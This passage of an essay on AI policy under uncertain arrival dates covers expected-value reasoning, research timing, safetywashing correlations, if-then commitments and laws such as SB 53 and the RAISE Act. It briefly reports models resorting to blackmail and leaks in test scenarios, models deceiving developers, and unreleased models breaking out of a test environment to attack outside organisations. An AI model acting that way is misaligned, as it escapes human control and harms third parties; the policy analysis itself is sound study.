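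But people who die while waiting are a permanent loss too. Winter and Bullock observe that regulations are often harder to change than people expect, so a long ban could also become permanent in practice.

This answer doesn't defeat the reply, but it shows how much a delay has to reduce the risk. Suppose that AI would have prevented every death during the delay, which is the most it could do. Just under 0.8% of the people now alive would then die because of a one-year delay, so the delay would be expected to save more of them than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would need a reduction of about 15 points. The argument from permanence therefore supports a short delay that makes AI a lot safer much more strongly than a long one that makes it slightly safer. The argument becomes stronger if future generations count as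 well.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Counting future generations creates another problem, because a very small probability can decide the choice when enough lives are at stake. Suppose that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future lives. Its expected value is 1,000 lives, so it would take priority over rescuing 900 people for certain. By the same reasoning, anyone could justify spending a government's whole budget on preventing a disaster by describing one that is large enough.

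Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal doesn't believe the promise, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes the problem worse. Some scholars argue that even a very low probability of an infinite loss outweighs a high probability of any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but doubt that it is much use for AI policy, because the benefits might also be infinite. Treating the loss as infinite also makes cutting the risk from 10% to 1% appear to achieve nothing, because the expected loss is infinite either way.

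None of this is a good reason to ignore a risk of several percent. If the chance that AI kills everyone is between 1% and 5%, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive is between 80 million and 400 million. That is a serious danger even without counting future generations, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Even for a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, about as many as a large industrial disaster might cause.

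The sceptic may still object that no evidence supports the estimate of several percent. That objection is about whether the estimate is right, and it needs an answer, but it differs from Pascal's mugging, which depends on accepting that the probability is tiny and acting on it anyway.

The same problem can arise when people estimate how much a single measure would help. A rule that reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million people now alive, so a government could justify it in the ordinary way. A million-dollar grant that reduced the risk by one part in a trillion would save an expected less than a hundredth of a life, so its supporters could defend it only by counting vast numbers of future people and trusting an estimate far too small for anyone to check.

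Winter and Bullock come close to this kind of reasoning when they say governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate transformative AI. They think a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the spending a thousand times over. A 5% chance isn't tiny, but "some positive impact" might be very small, and the same money could pay for vaccines or clean air.

### Testing a policy against many futures

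Analysts can also look for a policy that does reasonably well in most possible futures instead of the one that does best in the likeliest. RAND has used this approach, called robust decision-making, since well before the current concern about AI. In the process described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), decision-makers first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of each option under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. The group looks for changes to the plan that would prevent those failures, decides whether they are worth making, and repeats the process if necessary.

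A Californian water agency used the method to check a plan that had ignored climate change. In nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. These failures occurred only when rainfall dropped, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all at the same time. Checking supplies every five years and responding to any growing shortage cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding early investment in recycling and stored water cut it to 25.

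The method still involves probabilities. Twenty-five failures in 200 futures would mean a 12.5% chance of failure only if the futures were equally likely. But people can often agree on which futures would break a plan even if they disagree about how likely those futures are. RAND found that a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money under most assumptions about how generously Congress would compensate uninsured victims. Two government agencies had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would pay those victims nothing.

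*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies the method to AI policy. It tests 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much tasks depend on one another. Sytsma scores each combination on income growth, inequality, regret, and how often it achieves a chosen goal.

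Whichever goal Sytsma chose, the best policy combinations all strongly encouraged companies to make machines better at tasks they already do. Whether governments should also encourage automating new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation would spread on its own. For a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests moderately restraining the automation of new tasks. Very fast growth was harder to achieve because it required more specific policies and technological conditions.

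The study deals with growth and inequality, so it can't show whether the same policies would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Analysts understand how rain fills a reservoir much better than how a licensing law would affect the chance that people lose control of AI. Running a model of that law ten thousand times would show what follows from different assumptions, but not which assumptions are true.

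*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless recommends this kind of modelling for AI governance, though its author had not seen anyone use it there. One set of scenarios would begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and vary whether the chip factories survive, what the United States has stockpiled and how the Dutch government responds, because the company ASML makes essential chip-making machines in the Netherlands.

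The author warns that think tanks using the same model would share its mistakes. Plans that adapt to events also need early signs of when to change. The water agency could check every five years because shortages develop slowly. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their AI progress secret, so the author expects that some signs may appear only when it is already time to act.

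## Choosing research when the date is unknown

A government can issue an emergency order within weeks of seeing an early sign of danger, but research takes years, so funders and scientists have to choose projects before such signs appear. A project's value depends on the chance that it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, how large that effect would be, and how many other people would be working on the same problem in that case.

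### A book that may come out too late

In the Forethought essay, Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, about as long as a book takes to have an effect. The expected value of a book is therefore 80% of what it would be if the book were certain to be in time. After writing *The Precipice*, on risks to humanity's survival, Ord thought there was no time for another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed.

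A slow project that keeps 80% of its value is still the best choice unless a quick one is worth at least 80% of the slow project's full value. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

Someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 60% should value the same book at 40, so it would have to be two and a half times as good as a quick alternative. Several of the forecasts from autumn 2026 are closer to 60% than to Ord's figure.

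In these sums, late work is worth nothing. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that it still has value, because people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. If unfinished work kept a quarter of its value, a five-year programme would be worth 55 instead of 40 to the person with the 60% forecast.

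But AI may not take over safety research in time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new ideas. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. The paper recommends that researchers start building tools to automate safety work now, and that companies favour safety research when they decide who can use their AI.

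### What to do early and what to leave

Ord had already written about timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), for the Global Priorities Project. In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord assumed that most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away.

The main reason to delay research is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger comes from another kind, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

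Other work is worth more if people do it early. A field's direction is easier to change before it has many specialists in the wrong subject. People who train early can use their skills for longer, and recruits can find more recruits, so an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered.

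Ord therefore recommended concentrating on planning, training and recruitment for a decade, and on specific risks after that. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, anyone who followed this advice will have had about four years for research on specific risks, instead of the 15 to 25 that Ord expected.

Ord did want some early research, to find out which risks were credible and to attract academics. One reader thought attracting academics deserved more weight as a reason, because the way to attract researchers is to do interesting research rather than talk about it, which attracts people who like to talk.

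### Preparing for a date that few people expect

An uncertain date is another reason to start research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a problem of unknown difficulty. It might take ten years of one researcher's time, or a thousand, or a hundred thousand. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of one extra year of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the time AI arrives.

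If AI arrives early, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so x will be smaller and each extra year will matter more. The value of work aimed at AI that comes soon (S), compared with work aimed at AI that comes later (L), is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n measures how well people can already tell which work will be useful, and r is the total work each problem will receive. "Soon" meant the 20 years after 2015, and "later" meant the 50 years after that.

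Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at the early period was about three times as valuable, even though AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive then.

This model leaves out recruitment. If work attracts more work, a 1% increase in the total today will still be a 1% increase decades later, whenever AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later one. The ratio therefore becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work aimed at the later period about one and a half times as valuable.

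Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates varied so widely that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with their highest.

When the arrival date of AI is uncertain, doing safety work first is an advantage, because if AI arrives in 2028, nobody will get to do the work planned for 2035. One reader of Ord's article doubted this advantage, because whoever solves the easy problems leaves harder ones for everybody else. That objection is right if the arrival date is fixed.

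The same reasoning can help to divide a budget. Suppose funders have 100 to spend now, will have another 100 later if AI comes late, and give an early date a 40% chance. If each doubling of total spending is equally useful in both cases, they should spend 80 of the first 100 on research for the early date. The remaining 20 and the later 100 give the late case a total of 120, so the split between the two cases matches their 40% and 60% probabilities. If the early date had only a 20% chance, they should spend 40 on it.

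This assumes that the later money will arrive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), whose subtitle recommends "spending more now", named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The foundation collapsed that November along with FTX. Even if the money arrives, it can't buy everything. A funder in 2035 can hire researchers but can't give them the ten years of training they should have started in 2025.

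### Near dates or slow projects

People who emphasize near dates argue that few others are preparing for them, and that planners can already name the companies, countries and methods likely to be involved. On the blog Multiplier, tlevin applies the argument to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028, then make its holder 40% more effective each year through 2036.

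tlevin uses estimates from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. About 15% of their total importance falls before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. Someone who starts work immediately can influence the first two periods, worth 60. Someone who studies first misses the 15 but gets 45 × 1.4, or 63, so the degree is slightly better.

Now suppose that work before 2029 counts three times as much because so few people are doing it. Starting immediately is then worth 90, while studying first is still worth 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice. tlevin took the figure of three from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and accepts that it could be completely wrong.

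Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if what follows is good. They compare cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor estimates that, without a takeover, the future would be worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. The main reason is that a few people would be more likely to seize power in the 2027 case.

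If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. MacAskill and Taylor also admit that they might have favored a different date if they had made their estimates on a different day.

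People can therefore agree about the odds and still plan for different dates. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks people in AI companies and key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready then. Governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. Specialists in AI risk already hedge a lot, and Ord suspects that some have gone further and are betting on an early date.

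Ord thinks specialists now undervalue projects that take five years or more. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

This dispute is partly about how specialists divide their time now, which nobody seems to have measured. Ord says the current division is hard to know, and tlevin isn't sure it is far wrong. In the budget example, specialists who already spend 80 on the early date have the right balance if that date has a 40% chance, but should move half of that money elsewhere if the chance is 20%.

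Money set aside for late dates should go first to work that nobody can speed up later, such as training people and founding institutions. Detailed research on the AI systems of 2040 can wait, because nobody knows yet what those systems will be like.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Research can also change when dangerous AI systems arrive. People prefer assistants that understand them and give correct answers, so work meant to make a model do what people want may also make it more useful and capable. This research can make a given system less dangerous while causing more dangerous systems to arrive sooner.

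Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and other research lowers it by a tenth each year, so the next year of work will remove two percentage points. A project that removes one more point but brings transformative AI forward by a year would increase the overall risk. It would reduce the risk only if it brought AI forward by less than about six months. Someone who also counts the benefits lost to delay would accept a somewhat larger speed-up.

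In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety tests overlap with general progress. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking correlated with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, −100% means they are reversed, and 0% means they have no overall relationship.

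| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, score better on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also found that two common ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy differed widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy, at 95.5% and 20.1%.

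Some researchers argue that AI safety work should focus on problems that will remain as models grow, since larger models will probably solve the others anyway. This is good advice if those models arrive in time, but a company releasing a model next month still has to deal with the problems that model has.

The correlations don't show which research speeds up AI. A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a test, but a method that raises the score may not make models any more capable. And research on a problem with a low correlation might produce a discovery that improves every model.

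Later work suggests more caution about the numbers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, models judged whether records of AI agents' behaviour were safe. The correlation between how well models recognised safe records and how well they did on a general knowledge test was 0.85 for the first nine models, but fell to 0.16 with 20.

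More knowledgeable models also resorted to blackmail and leaked information more often in fictional scenarios. But *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. Greater capability improves some kinds of safety and worsens others, so one correlation isn't enough to decide which research to fund.

Some safety methods have the opposite problem and make models less capable. Researchers call this loss and the extra work of using a method the "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. It found that adding synthetic examples to a model's training data made models better aligned with little effect on their general abilities. A method that greatly reduced capability wouldn't speed up AI, but few companies would use it.

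### Whether to do it and whether to publish

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose correlation with capability, measured as Ren and colleagues suggest, is below a set limit. The limit could be looser if powerful AI is far from deployment, but should be tighter if much safety work remains.

Such a limit would be hard to apply. Ren and colleagues' method compares existing models on a test, and a new project has no models yet. A more direct check is to train the same model with and without the new technique and compare the two on ordinary capability tests, but someone has to develop the technique first.

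Other researchers would continue research even when it has dangerous uses. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods. It still opposes halting the research, because without safeguards criminals could use models more easily, and systems that act with little supervision could do serious harm by themselves.

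*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also accepts that some alignment work may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that people can control precisely will also obey a malicious user. It calls for research that prevents an AI takeover without giving users such precise control, and recommends that every technical alignment paper briefly assess whether its method would help people misuse AI.

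An assessment like this could help researchers decide whether to publish. Suppose that five developers contribute equally to the 20% risk, and that a new method would remove two percentage points if all of them used it. If other research would remove two points in the next year, publishing the method lowers the risk as long as it brings AI forward by less than a year. But if all five copy the part that makes training faster and only one adopts the part that makes models safer, publication must bring AI forward by less than about two and a half months to lower the risk. A researcher who expects this could give the method privately to developers who agree to use all of it.

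Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that committing early to a fixed share of computing power for safety has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. Even AI companies find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety, but the figure comes from one week of data that staff labelled as best they could. An outside funder trying to exclude research that speeds up AI would usually have even less information.

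## Choosing regulation that can be changed later

Governments usually know less than AI companies about which work is dangerous, and a detailed rule may no longer fit the technology a year or two after it passes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, April 2026) therefore recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on building the ability to regulate well later.

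Their case assumes that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will bring, or how best to manage it. It also assumes that a technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it.

The third assumption is aimed at people who want no regulation at all. Winter and Bullock point out that someone can think governments overregulated nuclear power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

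They accept that their strategy suits only some circumstances. If AI progress stalls, most of the preparation will have been unnecessary. If transformative AI is imminent and plainly dangerous, preparation will no longer be enough. The strategy is for the time in between, which will be short if the earlier forecasts from autumn 2026 are right.

### What governments would build

Most of the measures give governments information. Transparency rules make companies publish it, so that outside researchers can look for problems. Reporting rules make companies send it to a government office, which suits details that would reveal trade secrets if published. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The rule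 lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Audits would come next, to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Employees who warn the government about a serious danger would also get legal protection, even if their employer has broken no law. Covering legal conduct matters because releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal.

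Winter and Bullock would also give more money and a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. They want official security standards for model weights, which companies might have to meet to win federal contracts. Governments would get expert staff by paying more and keeping a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency.

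They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. An agency could have changed the figure much faster than legislators could pass another bill. But legislators had probably added the figure to reassure small companies, which would find a limit less reassuring if officials could easily lower it.

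### Whether these measures cost almost nothing

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and hardly affect innovation. This is probably right for reporting requirements, because Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of the state's current law requires what the major companies already say they do.

The claim is weaker if a company has to wait for approval. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month to its users. A report that takes $2 million of staff time to write costs 0.2% of one month's benefit. An audit that delays the release by two weeks costs about $500 million in lost benefit, 250 times as much as the report. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are a heavier burden than reports, though an audit of a company's general procedures need not delay any particular model.

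Even a rule that only requires companies to disclose information can go wrong. California passed a law requiring large online platforms to label content made with AI, but before it took effect, Governor Newsom asked legislators to fix it, warning of unintended consequences and threats to privacy. According to R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer describe state AI rules in general as costly and a threat to American leadership. They criticize a much wider set of laws than Winter and Bullock propose, but a company has to comply with all of them at once.

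Security measures can also slow research, because protecting model weights from foreign spies means limiting which staff and machines can access them. If a security standard is voluntary, companies can avoid this slowdown only by not following it.

In the announcement of their essay, Winter and Bullock concede that some safety measures hold back innovation. Their claim covers only selected measures that don't, so it doesn't apply to a measure that turns out to slow innovation. Legislators therefore have to check each proposal separately, above all for whether it makes anyone wait.

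### Four objections

Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), restating the proposal in July, compares this to giving the government a hammer and promising that it won't imagine nails. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that collecting reports and hiring experts are powers not easily abused.

A rough calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will need strict regulation, and that a prepared government would then limit the loss to 40 instead of 100. Suppose also that if AI turns out to be safe, a prepared government has a 10% chance of regulating it anyway, at a loss of 30. Preparing then prevents an expected loss of 12 and adds an expected loss of 2.4. It would do more harm than good only if the chance of regulating safe AI exceeded 50%. But someone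 who puts the chance of needing strict regulation below about 5% should reject the preparations even if the chance of regulating safe AI is only 10%.

Flexible rules may also weaken democratic control. An agency can change a rule faster if it skips public comment, but then the public loses its say. The Supreme Court has also limited how much power Congress can hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must balance flexibility against democratic control. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic and undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a crash programme.

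Winter and Bullock take most seriously the objection that governments might use their new abilities against opponents. They give the example of the US Department of War, which appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, people might want the government to have those same powers. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they don't propose broader emergency powers.

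This is a reasonable precaution, but a well-informed government without emergency powers might see the danger coming and still be unable to respond in time. Winter and Bullock note that the classic catastrophes require quick action by the executive, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Private bodies might regulate AI better than government agencies. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that governments license competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock like the idea but observe that the government still needs competent people to decide which regulators deserve a licence. A private body also can't force a company to obey when billions of dollars are at stake.

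One reader of Bullock's article doubted that the American government could build expert agencies, because the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Another observed that building the ability to act and using it are separate decisions, and that the second is harder.

### Rules that wait for a threshold

An if-then rule is an attempt to make part of that second decision in advance. It commits a company or government to a particular action if AI crosses a stated threshold. Karnofsky (2024) notes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that people can accept such a rule without agreeing on dates. People who expect dangerous AI soon will expect the rule to require strong precautions soon, while others will expect it to require little more than testing.

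Karnofsky gives an example of a threshold for weapons risk. A model crosses it if its advice could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined attackers would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. If it couldn't meet both conditions, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

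Nobody can test for this threshold directly without making the weapon. Researchers can instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. If a model fails them, it is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that it is. Models now outperform PhD-level experts on some biology tests, so easy questions can no longer rule out much, and developers need the laboratory trials.

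Who runs the tests also matters. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and a company that wants to release it has little reason to fix this. Karnofsky thinks if-then rules will probably succeed in the long run only if qualified outside auditors emerge and governments put the rules into law.

The threshold should trigger precautions before models become dangerous, because precautions take time to put in place. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that AI's hacking skills double about every five months. At that rate, a developer that needs ten months to improve its security has to start when a model is a quarter as capable as the dangerous one. If the doubling time halved, it would have to start at a sixteenth. A threshold that low would also delay many models that are still harmless.

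### Why a commitment may fail

A company that made a commitment when the threshold was distant may be much less willing to keep it once that means losing customers to a rival. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. Some promises could also include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a competitor without such a promise is about to build a more capable model. The clause means careful companies don't have to hold back alone, but if they all have it, one reckless competitor can release them all from their promises.

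People can also reinterpret the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 rule that would have paused AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things, or come close, and that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. Nobody made that commitment, so nobody broke a promise. The example may show that people get used to dangers they once thought intolerable, or that a threshold chosen in 2020 would have been too vague to be useful. Karnofsky warned that many early tests and precautions could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

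If-then rules work best where prevention is possible and a single event could be disastrous. They are less well suited to harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents, because it offers no obvious threshold. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Policies that are useful if the risk is small

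In August 2026, IFP proposed 23 measures to prepare for AI that automates AI research. It chose them using five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the danger proves unlikely. It shouldn't disadvantage cautious companies or countries, and it shouldn't create a regulator that people could easily misuse.

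Several of the measures do well on these criteria. IFP proposes spending at least $84 million a year on CAISI, enough for the 184 staff it recommended earlier, and another $80 million a year on looking for new pathogens in travellers, wastewater and hospitals. Together these come to about 50 cents a year for each American. The pathogen programme would be useful even if AI never helped anybody make a virus, because new viruses also arise naturally. A three-year programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software would also help against ordinary criminals.

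Tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment fit this approach less well. IFP wants them in order to extend America's lead and give it more time to manage the risks, but a longer lead makes people safer only if America is willing to use some of that time on precautions. If transformative AI is distant, the controls may also encourage China to build a stronger chip industry of its own, as Ord warned. IFP also wants Congress to make data centres easier to build, which might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

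IFP wants guidelines from CAISI that include if-then thresholds for automated AI research. It doesn't ask companies to commit to these thresholds yet, but it wants officials and companies to work out in advance how they would move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and useful applications.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put even more weight on society's ability to withstand harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want institutions to reform. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology.

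Resilience is attractive when the timing of a harm is unknown, because a hospital with working backups is safer whether an attack comes next month or in 2040. It also avoids most of the conflict between safety and innovation, because it doesn't withhold AI from anyone. Its weakness is that some harms can't be recovered from, and backups would help little if people permanently lost control of AI. Even in biology, IFP thinks attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment.

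### From reporting to mandatory tests

Some people who once favoured only transparency now think it is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic saw serious dangers ahead but not their exact form, so detailed laws would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws to collect evidence for better rules. After Mythos Preview, Amodei considers the evidence sufficient for such rules.

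Amodei wants AI regulation similar to that for aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

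Amodei's proposed rules don't meet Winter and Bullock's condition of imposing almost no burden, because companies would have to wait. Suppose testing delays each release by a month, which loses 10 units of benefit, and catches 80% of the models that would otherwise do 1,000 units of harm. Testing is then worthwhile if more than one release in 80 is that dangerous. If testing took a quarter as long, the threshold would fall to one in 320. The capacity Winter and Bullock want would therefore help justify mandatory tests at a lower level of risk, because a regulator with plenty of skilled testers could shorten the delay.

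The two positions differ mainly on timing. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary once dangerous systems are close, and Amodei thinks some dangerous systems already exist. Amodei runs a company that can afford the tests more easily than a new competitor could, which is a reason to examine the details closely. A fixed computation threshold could also become outdated, just as SB 1047's cost limit would have.

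### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American example of regulating to gather evidence. *New York's RAISE Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is modelled closely on it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), both apply their strictest duties to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with over 10^26 calculations. Those companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws set the threshold for "catastrophic" far below extinction, at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of property destroyed, in one incident.

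*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government checks. This approach has broad support. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety plans, despite opposition from Washington.

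The laws turn companies' if-then promises into legal duties, but let the companies choose the thresholds. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own plan, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Even the smallest company the act covers earns about $1.4 million a day. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. If a model approached a threshold, the company could therefore raise the threshold and explain why, though embarrassment may restrain it more than the fine.

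The reporting duties have gaps too. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. New York counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The laws therefore don't require developers to report some of the near misses from which governments could learn most.

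SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers. The special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer without that job who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report violations of law.

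New York's law will be only partly adjustable. A new state office can add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it will recommend changes to the law every year. But the thresholds for computation and revenue are in the statute, so changing them will take another vote. New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits before the law passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

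California may soon fill some of the gaps. Legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Another, SB 27, would limit how fast companies could advance AI. So SB 53 proved easy to build on, but it did not require companies to report the incidents that have alarmed people most.

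### Europe moves its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act has been taking effect in stages since August 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has now postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

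According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The EU had fixed the date when the rules would apply without knowing when the standards would be finished. It could have set the rules to apply a year after the standards appeared, so the deadline would have moved without a new law. But companies would have had no firm date to plan for, and anyone who wanted a longer delay could have tried to hold up the standards.

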